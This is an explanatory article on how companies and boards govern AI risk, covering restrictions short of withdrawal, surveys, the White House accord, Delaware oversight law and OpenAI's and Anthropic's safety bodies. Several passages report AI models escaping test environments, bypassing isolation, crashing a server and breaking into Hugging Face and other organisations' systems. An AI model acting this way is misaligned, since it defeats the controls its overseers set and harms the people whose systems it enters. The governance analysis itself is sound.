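# How companies govern AI risk while they keep using AI

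## What a company can do about AI risk besides withdrawing the product

AI risk governance is how a company decides which AI systems to build or use, assigns responsibility for the harm they may cause, monitors their behavior and deals with problems. Permanently withdrawing a system is the most drastic step a company can take. It is expensive and removes the system's benefits along with its harms, so companies mostly look for less drastic measures, such as warnings, spending limits, approval by a person or a temporary shutdown.

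### Developers, deployers and the harms they manage

A developer trains AI models, and a deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers one to customers. A bank that rents a language model to answer customers' questions is a deployer, and the firm that trained the model is the developer. A company can be both, as when a developer's staff write code with its own model. The distinction matters because developers and deployers can change different things. The developer can retrain the model or make a faster change that reaches every customer in an afternoon. The bank cannot change the model, but it decides which accounts the system can access and whether an employee reads an answer before a customer does.

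The most common harm is wrong output. A chatbot may quote a refund policy that does not exist, or a screening tool may reject a qualified loan applicant. Developers can reduce these errors through training and testing, but the deployer usually knows best how much harm an error would do in its business. Almost any company also has to worry about data leaks. An employee may paste customer records into an outside chatbot, or an AI assistant with access to the company's files may show one person's salary to another. Most of the remedies are up to the deployer, but a developer that stores its customers' conversations must also protect them.

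Unauthorised actions became a concern with AI agents, which can change files or issue payments as well as produce text. An agent with the wrong permissions can delete a database or pay the wrong supplier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. OpenAI also disclosed that a model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. That model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

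Misuse can occur even when an AI system works as its developer intended. A fraudster may use it to write a thousand persuasive letters, or an intruder may use it to get into a network. The developer can look for patterns of misuse across all its customers, while a company that deploys the system sees only its own users.

Severe harm is mainly a matter for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model could help someone carry out a large cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, or it could do serious damage without anyone asking it to. Few deployers can test for these risks. Anthropic warned prospective investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Reuters, quoted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

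### Measures between unrestricted use and withdrawal

Suppose a retailer's chat assistant, which answers customers' questions and issues refunds, starts making mistakes. The retailer has at least seven options besides withdrawing it. The table lists them from mildest to most severe, judged by how much use of the system the retailer loses.

| Measure | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Warn users | It puts a notice above the chat window that answers about warranties may be wrong, with a link to the actual terms. |
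| Limit tasks or permissions | It lets the assistant refund up to €50 and takes away its power to change delivery addresses. |
| Require human approval | It has the assistant prepare each refund, and an employee approves the refund before any money moves. |
| Narrow access | It offers the assistant only to customers in one country, or only to its own service staff. |
| Roll back | It returns to last month's version, which quoted the returns policy correctly. |
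| Suspend one function | It switches off refunds until the fault is fixed and retested, and the assistant goes on answering questions. |
| Suspend the system | It closes the chat window and sends customers to the telephone line until the assistant passes a stated set of tests. |

This order is rough, since human approval of every refund on a busy system may cost more than a rollback to a version that was nearly as good. A company might also combine measures, such as rolling back and lowering the refund limit on the same day. The right measures depend on how bad the harm could be and how sure the company is of the cause.

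A warning is easy to add, but it relies on the user to act on it, and it doesn't help when no user reads what an agent does. For agents, permissions usually matter more. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent. Letting it read a supplier's catalogue is one decision, and letting it place orders without approval is another. The second permission calls for spending limits, records of what the agent ordered, and a way to interrupt it when it goes wrong. A company that grants both permissions because the software came with them switched on has allowed orders without approval and not noticed.

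Rollback works only if somebody has kept the earlier version. A deployer that rents its model may depend on the developer to keep it. A developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. Suspension needs a fallback, such as the retailer's telephone line and enough people to answer it. Suspension differs from withdrawal in that the company states in advance the conditions for restarting the system.

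All seven measures also need a person with the authority to use them. Nordqvist reduces the guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to three questions for an operating team: who can authorise a system, who checks its actions, and who can stop it when its results fall outside its intended use.

### How often companies continue within limits

When large companies want to deploy AI before their governance and compliance rules are ready, most say they carry on with restrictions. *The New Realities of AI Governance* (IBM, 2026) reports that 56% continue within agreed risk limits while the rules catch up, and 33% delay deployment until the rules are ready. The figures come from a survey of 3,221 executives that the polling firm Censuswide conducted for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026. All of them worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European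 countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

IBM sells AI technology, consulting and software for governing AI, so it stands to gain when executives worry that their governance lags behind. The answers are also self-reported. Censuswide did not audit the companies, and executives who said their company continued within agreed limits did not have to produce the limits or say who had agreed to them. Because executives would like to be able to give that answer, the 56% probably includes some companies that continue without agreed limits.

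Censuswide asked about deployment that outpaces the rules, but a company whose system has just caused harm, like the retailer's, may behave differently. The survey offers only limited evidence on this. Four in five executives said an AI incident, defined as an agent failure, data exposure, a wrong decision driven by AI or a security breach, had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. The other 60% may still have acted, because a company can retrain staff or change its software without changing its policy, as Nordqvist notes.

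Agents make agreed limits harder to judge, because a limit that suited a chatbot for drafting emails may not suit an agent that pays invoices. In the same survey, 35% of executives said they already ran agents in production and 75% expected agents to have some autonomy in decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance could grow with the number of agents. When Censuswide asked what they would need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step, 32% named defined thresholds for bringing in a human and 29% named the ability to halt every agent in the company at once. Those shares look low for such basic measures, but some respondents may already have the measures in place, and IBM's published summary does not separate those companies from the ones that see no need.

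### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Somebody also has to check that a limit holds. On 29 September 2026, six companies agreed on who should do this for frontier models in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it, along with Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and leaders of five AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The text is one page long. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the title does not refer to machines that surpass people.

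The companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely, smaller or easier to notice.

1. The teams that develop and run the models operate the controls. They monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. They also keep models from hacking or otherwise getting into technical systems where they have no business.
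2. An internal team checks that the controls, the monitoring and the detection work, and that someone repairs the faults it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems in them.

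Under this scheme, for example, the engineers testing a model build a barrier to keep it off the internet and watch for attempts to cross it. The internal team tries to get through the barrier, checks whether the alarm went off, and follows up on the repair. The outside auditor runs its own test instead of relying on the internal team's word. The committee reads all three accounts and can ask the chief executive why a hole reported in March is still open in June.

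The four layers let companies keep training and releasing models within limits, since the companies promised to find and repair faults as they do so. The commitments cover companies that train and deploy frontier models, but not a hospital or insurer that buys an AI system. The basic division of work, in which one group runs the controls and another tests them, would also suit such a buyer.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty. It has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the steps whether or not anyone required them to, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

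Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His argument was partly practical, that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to examine (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Huang said that innovation and safety do not conflict, because safety is how a company earns trust. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, credited the companies with "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg and Amodei were more guarded, describing the agreement as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged it in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

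Safety advocates replied that no one can enforce a promise that is only morally binding. Common Dreams used the harshest verdict as its headline, *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, explained the objection most fully in remarks to NPR that Duball quotes. He argued that frontier developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another while the American people suffer the consequences. On this view, only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm. If Pascal is right, a better internal team will not help much, because the people above it have reasons to overrule it.

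Recent events give that objection some support. Deutscher points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that the leading developers' guardrails do not always work, as the Hugging Face breach showed. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported, citing company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before that breach. Executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. A defender of the accord could cite the same episode, since an outside auditor and an independent board committee are meant to hear warnings that executives would rather not hear. But this works only if the warnings reach them and the board is willing to act against its own management, and the accord leaves both to the companies.

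Companies are still subject to existing laws. OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach, and the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use the model's autonomous actions as an excuse. Anthropic told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Deployers have less guidance on their liability. Duball writes that without concrete rules it is hard to assess how liability falls on developers and deployers. Executives in IBM's survey also disagreed about who should be liable when an AI system causes significant harm. 20% thought that the deployer and the vendor should share liability in proportion, 14% would put it on the vendor, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist.

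## Setting up oversight by the board

A company's board appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. Most directors have other jobs and meet only a few times a year, so they cannot test a model or read a chatbot's conversations. Their job is to decide the questions in which managers have a personal stake.

The biggest of these is how much risk to take. A board's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk it has agreed to accept. Managers are badly placed to set it, because the company usually pays them for the sales or savings that an AI system brings. The board has to state its risk appetite specifically enough for a manager to notice when a system exceeds it. The board of the retailer with the chat assistant could decide that no AI system may pay out more than €50 without an employee's approval. It could tolerate one wrong answer in 200 about delivery dates, and none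 about product recalls. The head of customer service can check whether a system stays within these limits, which a general promise to use AI responsibly would not allow. A manager who wants a higher limit then has to ask the board for it.

Boards also decide how much to pay the executives who work within those limits, and whether to replace them. These powers matter most when executives and safety staff disagree, as they reportedly did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. In such disputes, the board is the only authority inside the company that safety staff can appeal to.

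If every report or appeal to the directors passes through the chief executive's office, the chief executive decides what they learn. Boards therefore have some people report to them directly, above all the head of internal audit, whose team tests whether controls work and is independent of the managers it examines. Many boards meet with that person without executives present. The board should also decide on the head of audit's pay and dismissal, since an auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive has a reason to soften bad news.

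### The duty of oversight in Delaware law

Directors who fail to watch for serious problems can be personally liable, although they rarely are. The leading cases come from Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm.

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote that a board must try in good faith to have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. He added that a claim that directors failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

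The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors can be liable if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. In both cases, they must know that they are not doing their job. The court treated such a failure as disloyalty to the company, which matters because a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million over its failure to report suspicious transactions, but its stockholders lost the case because the bank had a compliance programme that reported to the board.

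*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned an alleged total failure of board oversight. Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. According to the stockholders' complaint, the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. Managers had seen tests that found listeria, but the minutes contained no record of them telling the directors. Blue Bell argued that it followed the food regulators' rules. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because following those rules did not mean that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, a risk the court called "mission critical".

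In *Boeing* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied the same reasoning to two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing was far larger and had far more elaborate governance, but no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee focused on financial risk. According to the stockholders, the directors treated the first crash mainly as a publicity problem. Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, and their insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it.

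*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to officers, the senior managers below the board. Stockholders accused the company's former global head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for problems within their own area and report serious ones upwards. On this reasoning, a chief technology officer who hears that an AI agent keeps getting past its limits would have a duty to report it. Weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors, who had responded when they learned of the harassment.

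Most claims fail before trial. The claim belongs to the company, so a stockholder must first ask the board to sue, or show with specific facts that the directors could not impartially decide whether to sue themselves. The stockholder must then support an accusation of bad faith before having the right to question witnesses. The evidence comes mainly from board papers that stockholders may demand to inspect, a right that Delaware narrowed in 2025 to little beyond minutes and other formal records. Those records usually contain some sign of effort by the board. A board that received reports and made a poor decision normally wins, because its duty does not require it to decide well.

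No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim about AI as of December 2026. The closest guidance comes from cybersecurity, and it favours directors. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed a claim against the board of SolarWinds, a software company through which intruders had reached thousands of customers. The stockholders said the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack. Glasscock criticised that record, but two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and the stockholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke any law or that its directors acted in bad faith.

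A court might be less forgiving of a frontier developer's board. Dangerous models are roughly as central a risk to such a company as listeria was to Blue Bell, and the law now covers some of that risk. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, points out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework. If a developer did so, a stockholder could argue that the directors ignored a breach of law, which was missing in SolarWinds. For a deployer, the most likely case is more ordinary, such as a bank whose board never asked whether its AI lending tool complied with discrimination law.

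### Which directors should do the work

Neither Blue Bell nor Boeing had explicitly made a group of directors responsible for the risk that hurt it. A company can assign oversight of AI to the whole board or to one of several committees.

| Who oversees AI | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Every director hears the same facts, and the board can weigh risk together with strategy. | AI competes with everything else on the agenda, and nobody has to prepare. |
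| Audit committee | It already meets auditors without executives present and is used to chasing late repairs. | Accounts fill its meetings, and companies choose its members mainly for their financial skills. |
| Technology or risk committee | It has more time for technical questions and can look at AI, cybersecurity and suppliers together. | Many companies have no such committee, and one that also promotes new technology may go easy on it. |
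| Dedicated AI committee | It can study a system in depth and meet at short notice before a release. | Few boards have enough qualified members, and the other directors may stop paying attention. |

When Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the US by revenue, assign AI oversight to a board committee, they most often choose the audit committee. Niemann, who leads the Audit Committee Forum at the accounting firm EY, found that companies tended to describe the work in more detail when they gave it to another committee, such as technology or nominating and governance. Those companies also more often wrote the responsibility into the committee's charter. These findings cover only what companies publish, and a committee described in less detail in the annual filing may still ask better questions.

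For most deployers, an existing audit or risk committee is probably enough, provided that its charter mentions AI and the full board still sets the risk appetite. A separate committee makes more sense at a frontier developer, where releasing a model may be the largest risk the company takes in a year. The White House accord commits its signatories to having an independent one. Either kind of committee needs a way to act between scheduled meetings, so its chair should be able to call a meeting for the next day.

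### A one-page quarterly report

The committee needs a report short enough for its members to read in full. The example below is for the invented retailer at the end of September. In this report, an "exception" means permission to run a system without a control that the company's rules require.

| Part | Third quarter |
|---|---|
| Systems by risk class | High: 4 (last quarter 3). Medium: 11 (12). Low: 37 (32). The chat assistant moved from medium to high in July, when it began issuing refunds. |
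| Incidents | 2 serious. On 9 August the chat assistant paid 212 refunds twice, at a cost of €6,300, and staff switched refunds off after five hours. On 2 September an employee pasted 1,400 customers' addresses into a chatbot that the company had not approved. |
| Exceptions granted | 1. The operations director allowed the stock-ordering tool to run until 31 October without its quarterly accuracy test. This is the second extension. |
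| Overdue fixes | 2 of 9. The block on duplicate refunds is 24 days late (head of customer service). The log of changes to the pricing tool is 61 days late (head of pricing). |
| Decisions for the board | Whether to switch refunds back on at a limit of €20 on 15 October, or to wait for the block on duplicates. Management recommends restarting. Internal audit recommends waiting. |

Directors need last quarter's figures because they can learn little from a total of 52 systems unless they know it was 47 in June. Each late repair has a manager's name and a number of days beside it, so a director can ask that manager about it. Directors should also ask about the second extension for the stock-ordering tool, because managers who renew an exception every quarter have changed the company's rules without asking the board.

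Managers are most tempted to simplify the last row. They may prefer to settle a disagreement with internal audit beforehand and bring the board a single recommendation. The directors would then approve a restart without learning that anyone had objected. Internal audit should therefore check the figures and send its own comments directly to the committee. A serious incident should be reported to the committee's chair within a day or two, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

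The minutes should record what the directors decided and why. Under *Stone*, a clear report that the board received and ignored may hurt the directors more in court than a vague one. Vague reports are still risky, because Blue Bell's nearly empty record did not protect its directors.

### How many boards oversee AI

Published figures on board oversight of AI range from 8% to 98%. The 8% figure comes from ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), which reviewed the public disclosures of 3,048 US companies using data from January 2026. ISS advises investors on how to vote and sells ratings of corporate governance. The 98% figure comes from IBM's survey of executives in Europe and the Gulf. Niemann's figures for the Fortune 100 are from 2025.

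| Source | Companies | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 3,048 listed US companies | Companies that disclose board oversight of AI | 8% |
| Niemann | Fortune 100 | Companies that disclose giving AI to a board committee | 40%, up from 11% in 2024 |
| IBM's survey | Organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Executives who say responsibility for AI sits at board level | 98% |

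The two American figures are consistent when company size is considered. If 40 of the Fortune 100 disclose a committee, they make up at most about 40 of the 245 companies that ISS found. That leaves about 205 among the other 2,950, or 7%. The largest companies are far more likely to disclose a committee, perhaps because investors ask them more questions and they have more staff to write the answers. The 7% is rough because the two counts may not have used the same criteria.

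The gap between 8% and 98% comes more from what was asked than from differences between the companies. No US rule specifically requires a company to say who on its board oversees AI, so many boards may discuss it without disclosing that they do. A lack of disclosure therefore doesn't establish ISS's inference that most of these companies are using AI in a "policy vacuum". IBM's figure probably overstates board oversight. A board is ultimately responsible for everything a company does, so an executive can truthfully say that it is responsible for AI even if the directors have never discussed it. Neither figure measures how many boards read a regular report on AI and act on it. Committee charters and minutes would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish minutes.

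More companies disclose having a director with AI skills than disclose board oversight of AI. ISS counted 481 companies, or 16%, with at least one such director. Only 245 disclosed board oversight, so at least 236 companies report a director with AI skills without saying that the board oversees AI. Most companies with such a director have only one. In the five sectors where these directors are most common, only 128 companies have two or more, which is 4% of the whole sample. If a board's only director with AI skills resigns or misses a meeting, the other directors may have little basis for challenging what managers tell them.

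Among the Fortune 100, the share of companies mentioning AI in their directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44% between 2024 and 2025. Niemann found that the experience behind these mentions ranged from developing AI software to holding a certificate in AI ethics. Most of the companies that updated their directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. Some of those directors may have learned a good deal about AI in that year, but part of the increase surely comes from companies describing the same experience differently.

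Disclosure can spread quickly once investors expect it. The share of Fortune 100 companies that reported cybersecurity exercises, such as practising for an attack, rose from 3% in 2019 to 58% by 2025. Disclosure of AI oversight may spread in the same way, and faster than the oversight itself improves.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other first members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Before each major release, OpenAI's staff Safety Advisory Group does its own review, and then company leaders brief the committee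 on safety tests. The committee and the full board oversee model launches and can delay one until the company addresses the committee's concerns.

Its position became stronger, at least on paper, in October 2025. OpenAI then turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with the stockholders' profits. The nonprofit that had controlled OpenAI kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the change go ahead in return for 20 commitments, several of which concern the committee:

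- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release.
- In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must disregard the stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
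- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources that it reasonably needs.
- By late October 2026, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The committee has used its power. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that OpenAI had not resisted. This is better evidence than most companies can offer, but it is limited because OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A two-month delay over the chief executive's objections would be much stronger evidence than a two-day delay to finish a test.

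Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and is not a neutral judge, although it rated OpenAI as complying with the commitment on halting releases. Its September 2026 report is most persuasive on the breach of Hugging Face that July. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a security test on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this in time.

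The models in that episode were still in testing, so a power to delay releases could not have prevented it. The committee's right to approve safety and security actions might have covered the decision to resume testing. But OpenAI has never published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell whether that right applied.

Not For Private Gain also doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and it has no publicly known staff. At the time of the report, all but Kolter of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board, and six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run Nubank and BNY, banks that are OpenAI customers. Only Sam Altman, the chief executive, works for OpenAI, so the company's board has an independent majority under a narrow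 definition of independence. But a director whose own firm depends on OpenAI's models may still find it awkward to vote to hold one back.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. He has the technical expertise that the critics wanted. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% within three years and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He did not mention whether he would also sit on the company's board. If he does, his appointment will not satisfy the commitment to a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

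Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns among the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Managers may have made the decision without the committee having to insist, so it does not clearly count as a third use of the committee's power.

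### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned public sale of shares, the Trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on other matters put to stockholders generally. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the Trust. The newest trustee is the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, appointed in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

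The trustees' stock gives them no vote on whether to release a model. If they thought a new model was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to order the chief executive to wait, or replace some directors with people who would. That takes time, though the trustees may get some warning. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation required it to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article published four days before the filing, went further and described the Trust as able to block important decisions, on terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

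A trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. According to loops, on 7 October the Trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie. While the seat was empty, the trustees could not count on outvoting management, though they could change that by filling it.

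Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's committee is its board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both of their seats. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is exempt from some of Nasdaq's usual rules on independence. It is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance.

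Critics have called the Trust both too strong and too weak. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that independent guardians of a company's mission can hurt both investors and the mission. Their cautionary example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social aims after Unilever bought it. They think this danger can explain why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of investors remove the trustees. The Trust's designers had described such a check in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), with a required majority that grows as the technology becomes more powerful. Because of the same provision, AI Lab Watch doubted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the Trust could do anything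 stockholders disliked.

Both criticisms were made before the share offering, which moves much of the stockholders' power to the founders. Under the filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust could restrain outside investors who wanted to hurry a release, but it would be much weaker against founders whose employees supported them. Its influence should grow once most of the founders have left and their special votes have ended. Mowshowitz doubts that it would then act as a safety body, because he thinks it looks better suited to general good governance.

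Anthropic's directors also have looser instructions than OpenAI's. OpenAI's directors must disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, while Anthropic's must balance those interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as legal latitude for the board. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) see it as a weakness, since the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure the benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

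The Trust is not known to have stopped or delayed a model, and OpenAI's committee is not known to have stopped one permanently. The Trust's record is hard to interpret because its trustees may have agreed with every release, objected in private and got their way, or never looked closely enough to object.

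## Dividing responsibility among managers

Once the board has set the risk appetite, the managers who have to keep the company within it rarely all want the same thing. At the retailer, the head of customer service wants the chat assistant to close more cases, and the lawyers want it to promise less. The engineers may be the only people who know that last week's update changed its behaviour. Unless someone decides in advance who is responsible for which harm, each group can assume that another is handling it.

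### The three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, divide this work according to the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, set out how AI companies could adopt it. The model has three groups:

1. Operating teams build or run the AI system and manage its risks. At a developer, this duty starts with the researcher who leads a project and rises through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer.
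2. Risk specialists, such as the risk management and compliance teams, write the rules, advise the operating teams and challenge their work.
3. Internal audit checks the work of both other groups and reports to the board.

A deployer can use the same division on a smaller scale. Each AI system has a risk owner, a named manager who answers for the harm it may cause. The head of customer service is the risk owner for the retailer's chat assistant and had to answer for the 212 refunds it paid twice in August. Before launch, a risk specialist should have asked whether anyone had tested what happens when a customer sends the same request twice. Internal audit has to find out whether the specialist asked, and whether the new block on duplicates works.

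The groups need to stay separate. A lawyer who advises the customer service team on consumer law can still challenge the team's choices. But once the lawyer decides how the assistant words its refund offers, Schuett would count the lawyer as part of the operating team, and someone else has to challenge its choices.

In 2022 Schuett found no sign in public documents that the big technology companies or the smaller AI labs had adopted the model. The big companies had internal auditors, but they often neglected AI's risks to society. The labs usually had no internal audit team. Under the White House accord, five developers have since committed to having an internal team that tests their controls.

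### Objections to the model

Three groups cost more than one, and they may examine the same risk twice. Schuett accepts that duplication can waste money, but he prefers overlapping checks to gaps when the risks are catastrophic. The retailer could reasonably leave most of the checking of a tool that drafts product descriptions to the team that runs it.

Involving more people can also mean that nobody feels responsible. Schuett quotes two scholars of financial regulation, Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In 2013 a British parliamentary commission similarly concluded that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks, partly because risk and compliance staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who earned the profits. Britain kept the model, but since 2016 banks have had to tell regulators which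 senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, and regulators can penalise that manager personally. Naming a risk owner for each AI system follows the same idea, though usually no regulator enforces it.

Risk specialists also depend on the people they challenge. They may see only what the operating team shows them, and they may know less about the technology. A company can reduce this dependence by giving specialists their own access to test results and logs. Schuett treats such faults as reasons to improve the model rather than drop it. That is fair, but it lets a defender blame any failure on poor implementation, which makes the model hard to prove wrong.

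There is no good evidence that the model as a whole reduces harm, although it is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

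The best argument for the model is that it makes a company ask, for each risk, who manages it and who would notice if that person managed it badly.

### A charter for the risk committee

The operating teams and the specialists need somewhere to settle their disagreements. In many companies this is a risk committee of managers, which is separate from any committee of the board. Its charter should answer the questions that people will otherwise argue about on the day of a launch. The retailer's could look like this:

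| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| Members | Five members vote: the chief risk officer, who chairs, and the heads of legal, information security, engineering and customer service. The head of internal audit attends without a vote. Members do not vote on a system whose risk they own. |
| Quorum | Three voting members, including the chair or a named deputy, and the head of legal or of information security. |
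| Decisions | The committee decides whether a high-risk system may start work or receive a new permission, and whether to grant an exception. |
| Advice | It advises the board on risk appetite and the chief executive on which AI projects to fund. |
| Ties and appeals | A tied vote is a refusal. The risk owner may appeal against any refusal to the chief executive, who replies in writing and sends a copy to the board's audit committee. |
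| Urgent cases | The chair or any two members may restrict or suspend a system at once. The full committee meets within three working days to confirm or lift the restriction. Nobody may use this procedure to approve a release. |
| Exceptions | Each exception names the missing control, the risk owner and an end date at most 90 days away. On that date the system stops unless the control is in place. The committee may renew an exception once. Only the board's audit committee may renew it again. |

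The head of internal audit has no vote because auditors cannot impartially examine a decision they helped make. The quorum prevents the heads of engineering and customer service, who may both be eager to launch, from approving a system with only a sympathetic chair present. Ties will be fairly common despite the odd number of members, because a member who owns the system does not vote on it, which leaves four voters. A tie counts as a refusal, so the people who want to take the risk have to persuade a majority.

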